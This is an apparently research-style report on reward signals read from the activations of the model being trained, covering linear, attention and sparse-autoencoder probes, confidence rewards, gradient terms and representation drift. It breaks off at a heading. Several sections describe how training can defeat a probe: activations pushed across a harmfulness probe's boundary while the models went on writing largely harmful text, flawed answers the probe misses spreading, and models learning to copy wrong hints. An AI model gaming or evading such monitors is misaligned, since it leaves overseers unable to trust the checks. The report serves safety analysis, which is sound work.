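# Reward signals computed from the representations of the model being optimized

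## Rewards read from a model's activations

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the score usually comes from outside, such as from a person comparing two answers, a program testing code, or a second model grading an essay. An internal reward is a score calculated from some of the numbers a language model computes while processing an answer. Researchers have built such rewards from small classifiers that detect factual errors, from added output layers that predict human preferences, and from a model's confidence in its own words.

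Rewards are harder to interpret when they are computed from the activations of the model being trained. Those activations depend on the model's weights, which change with every update. An update can therefore change the model's behaviour, how the reward measures that behaviour, or both, and a rising score looks the same in each case.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling software draws one. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A reward is a number $r(x,y)$ for the output $y$ that the policy wrote in response to the prompt $x$. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, set out the usual objective.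 With one reward per output it reads

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x))$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with weights $\theta$. The left-hand term is the average reward over the policy's outputs. The other term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to output probabilities and does not directly limit the network's activations.

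No one can score every possible output, so training works from samples. The policy writes an answer, the reward function scores it, and an update nudges the weights to make a well-scored answer more likely. This is the policy-gradient method. Its classic form, REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

$$(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum is the change in weights that would make this answer more likely, token by token. The bracket sets the size and direction of that change. The term $\bar r(x)$ is a baseline, roughly the expected score for this prompt, so an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

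A popular way to get the baseline is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives answer $i$ the advantage $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, four answers that score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four answers that score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 get exactly the same advantages. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward therefore has no effect on the update, while tiny differences in score, if they are the only ones in the group, produce a full-sized update. This matters for internal rewards because their small fluctuations may be meaningless.

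### From activations to a score

A language model turns a prompt into output probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the text. These vectors are called activations, hidden states or representations. Training determines what they encode, and researchers find out afterwards.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations the text produces in a network. To fit one, a researcher collects labelled texts (correct and incorrect answers, say), runs them through the network, saves the activations at some layer, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The network's weights don't change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind at Google DeepMind, which use activations from a layer in the middle of the model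 to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe on the last token of the prompt that predicts, before the model has written any code, whether the code will pass its tests. Its AUROC is 0.881, while prompt length alone gets 0.657. A good probe score can thus rest partly on a simple feature such as length, which matters more when the probe is used as a reward than when it is only used for measurement.

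An internal reward puts a readout such as a probe into the training loop:

1. The policy writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The training software feeds $x$ and $y$ together through a network, the source copy, which is the copy of the model whose activations it reads. This pass writes no new text.
3. At a chosen layer the software records the activations $h(x,y)$, one vector of $d$ numbers per token.
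4. The function $\mathrm{pool}$ turns the many vectors into one, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last.
5. The readout multiplies each of the $d$ numbers by a weight from the list $w$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$.
6. A scaling function $g$ puts the result into a convenient range. A common choice is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1.

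In one line:

$$r(x,y) = g(w \cdot \mathrm{pool}(h(x,y)) + b)$$

Suppose a toy network has two numbers per token, and the activations for a two-token answer are (1, 0) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 1). With $w = (0.5, -1)$ and $b = 0.2$, the readout gives $1 - 1 + 0.2 = 0.2$, and the sigmoid turns that into a reward of about 0.55. The arithmetic is the same in real networks, which have thousands of numbers per token.

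*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a simple way to use a model's activations to tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The method averages the activations over all tokens of a solution, compresses the average to 50 numbers and fits a linear classifier. When tested on solutions to competition mathematics problems by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the classifier was roughly 80% accurate at every layer.

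The formula does not show that the activations $h$ depend on the weights of the source copy. A researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to the activations that one particular set of weights produced. If those weights change, the same $w$ and $b$ may no longer fit the new activations.

### Kinds of readout

The linear probe with mean pooling applies the formula above directly. Its weakness is that it weights every token equally, so one false claim in a long answer barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and some of their replacements use the highest token score instead of the mean.

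An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. With $a_j$ for the activation of token $j$, its score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_k \cdot a_j)\,(v_k \cdot a_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_k \cdot a_j)}$$

In each of the $H$ heads, one learned vector, $q_k$, sets a token's weight and another, $v_k$, sets its score. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small network. Because the weights depend on the activations, a change in the activations can alter both how much each token counts and how it scores. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use attention probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing its own factual errors.

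Both kinds of probe leave a reader with a list of weights over numbers that mean nothing individually. A sparse autoencoder tries to fix that. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features of which only a few are active at once, and then to rebuild the original from that list. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a reward on top of such features in a system they call SARM. They take the activation of the last token at the middle layer of a Llama-3 model and encode it into feature strengths $z_1, \dots, z_M$. The reward is then

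$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i w_i$$

There are 16 times as many features as numbers in the activation. The encoder keeps only the strongest features, at most 3 for every 64 numbers in the activation. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that means 65,536 features, with at most 192 active.

Zhang and colleagues train SARM in two stages. They first train the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text. They then freeze its encoder, discard the layers above it, and train the layers below together with the weights $w_i$ on pairs of answers of which people prefer one. This stage uses the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. One can inspect a score by looking at the features and their weights. For example, feature 58353 responds to calculation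 and programming and has a small positive weight, while feature 60427 responds to ethical considerations. One can also edit a weight directly to change which answers score highly. Zhang and colleagues report better scores than conventional reward models on a standard benchmark. A drawback, as *SteerRM* (2026) points out, is that one has to build and train a new reward model.

SARM also has a small version of the problem this report covers. Its second stage changes the layers that feed the frozen encoder, so a feature may stop responding to the same things as before. Zhang and colleagues rightly label the features after this training.

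A reward head is the older and simpler design. It replaces the layer of a language model that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying such models, treats the head as a linear function of the activations, which makes it mathematically a linear probe on one token. Unlike a probe, a reward head is usually trained together with the whole network, so the activations adapt to producing the score. Most reward heads sit on a separate model, but they can also use the policy's hidden states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called R2M, which keeps retraining the head as the policy changes.

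Output confidence needs no added readout at all. A language model computes its token probabilities from the last hidden state $h_t$ as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_t + b_o)$, in the notation of *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026). The matrix $W_o$ turns the activations into one number per token of the vocabulary, and the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. A reward for confidence therefore reads the activations one step further downstream, through the model's own output layer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the common formulas. One of them is

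$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Self-certainty, a close relative, measures how far the probabilities are from uniform.

This readout isn't fitted, so it requires no labels. Using it as a reward assumes that confident answers are more often correct, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that optimization can weaken the link between confidence and correctness. Unlike a probe's $w$, which stays fixed unless someone refits it, $W_o$ usually belongs to the policy and trains with it. If the source copy is the policy itself, the activations and the readout can both change during training.

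Rewards can also be computed from other internal quantities. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) introduces a reward model that scores a model's reasoning from signals in that model's attention components. The reward model has about 46 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Why anyone wants such a reward

The plainest reason to read rewards from activations is cost. A monitored model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a few multiplications. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes match prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving in training is smaller but still large. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that using a large model with web search would have cost $344,064. Fitting the probe can also be cheap. In *Small Language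 Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labeling 500 responses to fit the reward probe cost about $2.43. The saving depends on which copy of the model supplies the activations, because a copy that would not otherwise run adds its own computing cost.

Another reason to read rewards from activations is that they cover more tasks. The most trustworthy rewards come from a verifier, an external check of an output, such as a program that tests whether an equation is right. But a verifier needs a question with a checkable answer, which many tasks lack. Even where a verifier exists, it often gives only a single pass or fail at the end of a long piece of reasoning. A readout of the activations can give a graded score for any text, or for each sentence in it, though on some texts the score is worthless.

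One reason to read rewards from activations is that a model may encode facts it does not state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers a testable definition of this idea. For each question, it measures knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The paper compares a linear probe on the hidden states with methods that use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether an answer is right. The test covers about 1,700 factual questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 1,000 sampled answers per question.

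The probe did better in every comparison, with an average relative gap of 40%. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" practically none, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and every correct candidate above every incorrect one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. On trials where the model answered incorrectly, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739.

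However, the gap varies a lot, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A probe that beats the model's own output probabilities may also do worse than a separate predictor that only reads the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on reasoning problems, using the first 48 tokens of solutions that have not yet stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states predicts eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple word-statistics classifier that uses the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Across questions, however, the hidden states do not beat a fine-tuned language model that reads the text. The answer given in the full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) is "Mostly Not".

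These findings are compatible, because a model's hidden states can contain more information than its answers reveal but no more than a capable outside grader could work out. For a reward, the comparison with the grader matters most, because such a grader is usually the alternative to an internal reward. Where the grader does as well, the internal reward's only remaining advantage is that it takes less compute.

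### Which copy supplies the activations

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) trained game-playing agents in mazes where rewards were rare. They added artificial tasks with their own rewards so that the network could keep learning between real ones. One of these tasks, "feature control", rewarded the agent for activating its own hidden units. For each unit in the second hidden layer, a separate auxiliary policy learned which actions would maximize that unit's activation. The researchers reasoned that a trained network's units already respond to things that matter in the game, so learning to control them should be useful practice.

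The agent never acted on these auxiliary policies, which were there to shape the layers they shared with the main policy. Jaderberg and colleagues tried feature control on one maze level and saw an improvement, which they call preliminary. The paper's main results come from other tasks, chiefly one that rewarded changes in the screen's pixels.

In feature control, training kept changing the units whose activity it rewarded, a peculiarity that the rest of this report examines. A unit could become more active because the agent had walked to a different part of the maze, or because the unit had come to respond more strongly to the same view. This mattered little in 2016 because the auxiliary policies controlled nothing, but it matters much more when an internal reward determines what a language model learns to write.

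Three terms keep the possibilities apart. Representation drift is a change in the activations that the same text produces, caused by updates to the weights. A score rises by the representation route when the same outputs earn more because their activations have drifted. It rises by the text route when the policy writes different outputs which the readout overrates. Which of these can happen depends largely on the source copy, and there are four choices:

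- The live copy is the policy with its current weights. It reflects whatever the policy has just learned, and drift reaches the score at every update.
- A lagged copy is an earlier state of the policy, refreshed at intervals or by slow averaging of weights. Drift reaches the score late. Reinforcement learning has long used such copies for other purposes: Jaderberg and colleagues compute the targets for their value estimates from earlier parameters.
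- A frozen copy keeps the same weights throughout, usually those of the model at the start of training. Prasad and colleagues read their rewards from one. With a fixed readout, the same text always gets the same score.
- A different model can supply the activations, as SARM does with a Llama network of its own. If its weights stay fixed, the score is as steady as with a frozen copy.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the choice between a frozen encoder and the evolving policy "a key design question", and adds that freezing needs no extra memory where the KL penalty already keeps a reference model loaded. Freezing prevents the policy from exploiting the reward by changing the representations it is read from. The policy can still exploit the reward through the text it writes, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*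 (2026) observes of a reward read from a frozen base model.

The live copy also has an advantage if the purpose of an internal reward is to use what the policy encodes but does not state, because a frozen copy encodes only what the model had learned before training began. Huang and colleagues make a related argument about fixed reward models in general, which is that their scores become less reliable as the policy changes and writes texts unlike those used to fit the reward. A source copy that changes with the policy might keep up, but it would no longer give the same text a fixed score.

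## What training changes when the reward depends on the model's own weights

The policy-gradient formula treats an update as a change in how likely the policy is to write an answer, while the answer's score stays put. With a live copy the score moves too. Writing the activations as $h_\theta(x,y)$, to show that they depend on the current weights, and leaving aside the KL penalty, the objective is

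$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(h_\theta(x,y))] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(h_\theta(x,y))$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice in each item of the sum, once in the probability and once in the score. The product rule therefore gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta r$$

Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the left-hand sum is an average over sampled answers as well:

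$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta r(h_\theta(x,y))]$$

The left-hand part, the behaviour term, makes high-scoring answers more likely and needs only the value of the reward. The right-hand part, the reading term, raises the score of a fixed text by changing the activations the text produces, which requires the derivative of the reward. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derived the general version for any mixture of random sampling and differentiable functions. They call the two parts the score-function term and the pathwise term.

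### Which methods use which term

Ordinary policy gradient computes only the behaviour term. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, the reward enters as a number that weights the update, and no derivative passes through it. The same method therefore works with a human judge, a robot or a program that checks answers. If the reward does not depend on the weights, the behaviour term is the whole gradient. With a live copy, however, the update follows the gradient of an objective slightly different from $J$, in which every text keeps the reading it had at the start of the step.

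The alternative is to put the probe's score straight into the loss and differentiate through it, which brings in the reading term. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda lists both options in the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, and describes the differentiable one as giving "strong gradient signals on how to break it". *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports what this can look like. The experiment trained chat models that had no working refusal mechanism against a harmfulness probe. When the probe's own weights stayed fixed, training moved the activations across its decision boundary, and the models went on writing largely harmful text. The activations still encoded harmfulness in linear form. (The probe was frozen in that test, but it read a live model.)

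When the reward is read from a frozen copy of the model, the reading term is zero, because the activations depend on the old weights and not on $\theta$. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks and scores those tasks with a probe, gives this as its reason for reading a frozen reference model. With the frozen copy, policy gradient is again the exact gradient.

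In some methods the reading term is wanted. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the policy write some reasoning $z$, append the reference answer $y^*$ from the dataset, and use the policy's own probability of that answer as the reward, $R = \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)$. Both terms survive in their gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z|x) + R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\big]$$

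The right-hand part is the reading term, since $\nabla R = R\,\nabla \log R$. It trains the policy to give the reference answer, most strongly after reasoning that already makes that answer likely. Raising this reading is harmless because a policy that assigns the right answer a higher probability will give it more often. Earlier methods gave $\nabla \log R$ a constant weight of 1 instead of $R$. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't match its reasoning, such as "6" after reasoning that ends with 7 apples. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model. *RLPR* (2025) also rewards the probability of the reference answer, but describes the reading term in Zhou and colleagues' method as an auxiliary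 fine-tuning objective, although it is one of the two terms in the exact gradient.

Confidence rewards can work through either the reading term or the behaviour term. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes one method, EM-FT, that directly minimizes the entropy of the policy's token probabilities, and another, EM-RL, that uses an entropy-based score as a REINFORCE reward. EM-FT works through the reading term and EM-RL through the behaviour term.

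Which term a program computes is easy to get wrong, and the KL penalty shows how. Its usual estimate, $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, is itself a score that depends on the policy's weights. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers simply differentiate an estimate of this kind, which keeps the reading term and drops the behaviour term. For the plain log-ratio, the reading term averages to zero:

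$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The resulting penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. In Tang and Munos's small simulation, the divergence went up, although the penalty was meant to reduce it. When the reward is the log-probability of the policy's own answer, the gradient through the reward also averages to zero, so omitting it, as ordinary policy gradient does, doesn't change the expected update.

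### A worked example

Take a toy policy with two possible responses. It gives the flagged one with probability $\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the probe's reading of that response is $u$. The other response reads 0. The reward is minus the reading, so

$$J = -\sigma(a)\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = -\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = -\sigma(a)$$

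At $a = 0$ and $u = 2$, the policy gives the flagged response half the time, and both derivatives equal −0.5, so the full gradient changes the behaviour and the reading equally. A step size of 0.4 moves $a$ to −0.2 and $u$ to 1.8, which raises $J$ from −1 to −0.81. Policy gradient changes only $a$ and raises $J$ to −0.90. About half of the full gradient's gain therefore comes from a lower reading of the same response.

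The even split depends on the starting point. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $(1-\sigma(a))u$ times the derivative with respect to $u$. If the policy gives the flagged response 95% of the time and $u = 2$, the derivatives are −0.095 for $a$ and −0.95 for $u$, so the gradient is ten times as large for the reading as for the behaviour. The more often the policy gives the flagged response, the more of the gradient goes into changing the reading. The split also depends on how easily the reading moves. If a weight $c$ sets the reading through $u = 3c$, a gradient step with the same learning rate moves $u$ nine times as far. In a real network, no one knows these ratios in advance.

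Longer training with the full gradient goes wrong in an instructive way. For very small steps, dividing one derivative by the other gives $da/du = (1-\sigma(a))u$, which integrates to

$$a + e^a = \frac{u^2}{2} - 1$$

As the reading $u$ falls from 2 to 0, the probability of the flagged response falls from 50% to about 22%. Below zero, the flagged response scores better than the other one, so the behaviour term changes sign and starts to reinforce it. By the time $u$ reaches −2, the flagged response's probability is back at 50%, even though the score has risen from −1 to 1 without ever falling. Under policy gradient alone, $u$ stays at 2 and the probability of the flagged response falls toward zero.

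### Side effects through shared weights

That last result relies on $a$ and $u$ having separate weights, but in a network they share weights. Let one weight $w$ control both, with $a = w$ and $u = 2 + w$. Policy gradient treats the reading as the constant 2 and computes a derivative of −0.5, as before. The step changes $w$ to −0.2, which makes the flagged response less likely but also lowers $u$ to 1.8. $J$ ends at −0.81, the same value the full gradient produced with separate weights.

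If $u = 2 - w$ instead, the same step raises the reading to 2.2, and $J$ barely improves, to −0.99, even though the flagged response has become rarer. The reading term puts direct pressure on the probe, always pushing the reading in the direction that raises the score, whereas policy gradient puts indirect pressure on it through a side effect that can raise or lower the score.

*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) shows that a policy gradient can be taken with respect to a hidden activation as well as a weight. This gradient measures how a change in the activation would alter the expected reward through the policy's behaviour. If a probe reads activations that also help produce the response, an update that changes the response will tend to change the probe's reading as a side effect. This can happen even when the probe isn't part of the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains models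 with verifiable rewards. In the runs that collapsed, an old probe's average scores on underivable problems ended up on the wrong side of its cutoff, though its ranking largely held.

An equation from evolutionary biology separates the two kinds of change after the fact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, to a model before and after an update. Let $s_t(x,y)$ be the reading of a text at step $t$, $T_t$ its average over the policy's outputs, and $\omega_t$ the factor by which the update multiplies the text's probability. Then

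$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

The covariance, called selection, raises the average reading when texts with high readings become more likely. The other part, called transmission, is the change in the readings of the texts themselves. In the shared-weight example with $u = 2 + w$, the average reading falls from 1 to 0.81, with selection accounting for −0.10 and transmission for −0.09. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from changes in the representations, even though the method had dropped the reading term. The Price equation includes such side effects because it describes the actual change in the average, not only the pressure from training that a gradient describes.

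Soubki and colleagues also found a way to rule out transmission while using a live copy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics and tracked 15 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 12, but attached trainable weights only to later layers. The same text therefore produced the same activations at layer 12 throughout training. The average feature activations still changed. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger and those that correlated with wrong answers generally grew weaker, although the reward depended only on correctness. Predictions based on selection alone had a correlation of 0.98 with the step-by-step changes. A probe at layer 12 is as stable on such a model as on a frozen copy. The drawback is that everything up to that layer stays untrained, which Soubki and colleagues concede may be impractical in realistic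 settings.

### Why dropping the reading term does not make the reward safe

Policy gradient does provide much less information than differentiating through the probe. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the pooled activations is the probe's weights $w$ (scaled by the slope of $g$), so differentiating gives thousands of numbers that specify how the activations should move. A scalar reward gives one number per answer and leaves the rest to trial and error. A probe probably lasts longer under the scalar reward, but Nanda writes that how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients is an open question. One commenter on the essay guesses that reinforcement learning does more damage in the end, because differentiating through a probe will mostly disable that one probe, while a policy trained by reward may learn to avoid detection in ways that carry over to other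 probes. The mathematics gives some support to the claim about differentiating, since the reading term pushes activations along a single direction and may leave the property readable along others, but the claim that damage from reinforcement learning spreads further is still a guess.

Policy gradient reinforces whatever scores well, regardless of why. If a probe misses one flawed answer in fifty, that answer gets the same reward as a sound one, and the update makes it and similar answers more likely. This happens whenever the model samples such an answer, even if no gradient passes through the probe. Training can fail even when the probe is accurate. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles, where a linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly. Performance collapsed when they added that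 probe to the reward.

A live copy adds a further problem, because each update also changes the reward function. Suppose an update improves the model's arithmetic and, as a side effect, lowers the probe's suspicion reading for one kind of flawed answer. At the next step, those answers score above the rest of their group, and policy gradient makes them more common, even though no gradient passes through the probe. A uniform shift in the readings would cancel in the group comparison, but there is no obvious reason for the drift to be uniform.

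### Selection and existing variation

Defenders of probe rewards reasonably reply that training should mostly change the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only select among answers the policy already writes, and if the probe is accurate at the start, nearly all the variation in its scores comes from real differences in behaviour rather than from the probe's mistakes.

The theory supports the premise. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever cognitive patterns led to reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update in which the change in an output's probability is proportional to its current probability. This update has the same form as the replicator equation for competing species. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the pattern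 rich-get-richer. In a simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait cannot grow if no answer displays it, however well it would correlate with reward.

Suppose 50% of a policy's answers are sound, 49% have flaws that the probe detects, and 1% have flaws that it misses. Let each share $p_i$ change at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is the reward for that type of answer and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If detected flawed answers score 0 and all others score 1, the detected ones disappear and the other two types keep their 50:1 ratio. The policy ends with about 98% sound answers and 2% flawed ones, which is a large improvement, but the probe detects none of the remaining flaws.

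Now suppose sound answers score 0.9, while flawed answers that the probe misses still score 1. Early on, the result looks much the same. At time 5, 96% of answers are sound and 3% are flawed answers that the probe misses. But the ratio of these flawed answers to sound ones grows as $e^{0.1t}$, and at about time 39 the two are equally common. After that, the flawed answers increasingly outnumber the sound ones. Starting the flawed answers at 0.01%, a hundred times rarer, would only delay the crossing to about time 85, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

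GRPO would probably shorten that time, because once the caught answers are gone, most reward differences within a group are small but still produce full-sized updates.

Variety in the training tasks can also favour a behaviour that is rare at the start. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviours that score well without it. The reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs. A way of writing that lowers a probe's suspicion score on every kind of task might have the same advantage over skills that each help on only one, though the toy model does not cover probes.

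The argument also assumes that the variation that best predicts reward is the variation the trainer cares about. Soubki and colleagues gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from "another person", and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right half the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint, and two runs in three did at 75% and 90%. Wrong hints had almost no effect when hints were right 25% of the time or less. The model could learn the arithmetic, since it reached 99% when trained without hints. Copying was presumably easier to find, and it earned enough reward to spread where hints were usually right. Runs with the same hint accuracy also ended differently, which suggests that luck matters and that the starting variation is therefore an unreliable guide to the result.

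A trainer can measure some of this before training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* computes the variance of the reward over outputs from the base policy, because a probe that classifies held-out examples well can still give all of the policy's own outputs almost the same score, leaving nothing to learn from. The variance doesn't show why scores differ. To test the defenders' argument, a trainer would have to check a sample of outputs independently, measure how much of the difference in score reflects real differences in quality, and repeat this during training, because training removes the real differences first.

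This reassurance does not apply when a probe score is part of a differentiable loss. In the toy example, if the policy always gives the flagged response, policy gradient has no alternative to select, so the derivative for $a$ is zero, while the derivative for $u$ is −1, its largest possible magnitude.

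## How shifting representations distort the score

Representations can drift as a by-product of ordinary training, such as training to solve equations or write code. This drift isn't directed at the score, so it may raise scores, lower them or change their order. For a linear probe, one can work out by hand which changes damage the reward and which the training method cancels.

### Four kinds of drift

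If training adds the same vector $c$ to the activations of every answer, a probe with weights $w$ changes every score by $w \cdot c$, and the GRPO advantages stay the same. This holds even if $c$ differs between prompts, because each group contains answers to only one prompt. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses sparse-autoencoder features to decide which tokens of an answer deserve credit, includes a proof that a per-question offset does not change the expected update.

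Robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements undergo something close to a common shift. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves these models partly by changing vectors that the network adds directly to its hidden states. These changes point along directions that help predict whether an attempt will succeed. A success probe might therefore score every attempt higher after training, including failures. GRPO would cancel this increase, but a rule that rewards every score above a fixed cutoff would not.

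Rescaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number, so the gaps between the probe's scores grow or shrink by that factor. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this effect. Without that division, rescaling acts like a change in the learning rate. If a trainer adds the probe's score to another reward before normalizing, rescaling also changes the probe's weight relative to that reward.

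Rotation is more serious. Let $\Delta$ be the average activation of good answers minus that of bad answers. The margin between their average scores is

$$w \cdot \Delta = \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and the probe direction $w$. If $\Delta$ starts out along $w$ and keeps its length, turning it by 60° halves the margin. At 90° the margin is zero, and beyond that bad answers score higher on average than good ones.

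A smaller margin can make the score less reliable because scores also vary with things like length, and that variation need not shrink with the margin. If only quality affected the score, normalization would restore the margin. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a standard formula for two bell-shaped groups of scores with equal spread, $\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the margin in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $d = 2$, the AUROC is 0.92. A 60° rotation reduces $d$ to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76.

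The remaining case is a shift that affects only some outputs, such as those with numbered steps. Normalization can't remove this shift, because the shift changes the differences in score that GRPO rewards.

Take four answers to one prompt. Quality adds 1 to a good answer's score and subtracts 1 from a bad answer's, while length adds 0.5 to a long answer's score and subtracts 0.5 from a short answer's. Their GRPO advantages under each kind of drift are:

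| Change | Good, long | Good, short | Bad, long | Bad, short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All scores rise by 4 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All scores double | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Quality difference turns by 60° | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Quality difference turns by 120° | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Only the long bad answer rises by 3 | 0.51 | −0.17 | 1.18 | −1.52 |

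After the 60° rotation, a short good answer scores no higher than a long bad one. With either of the last two changes, training reinforces the long bad answer more strongly than the other three.

### How a sigmoid turns a harmless shift into a harmful one

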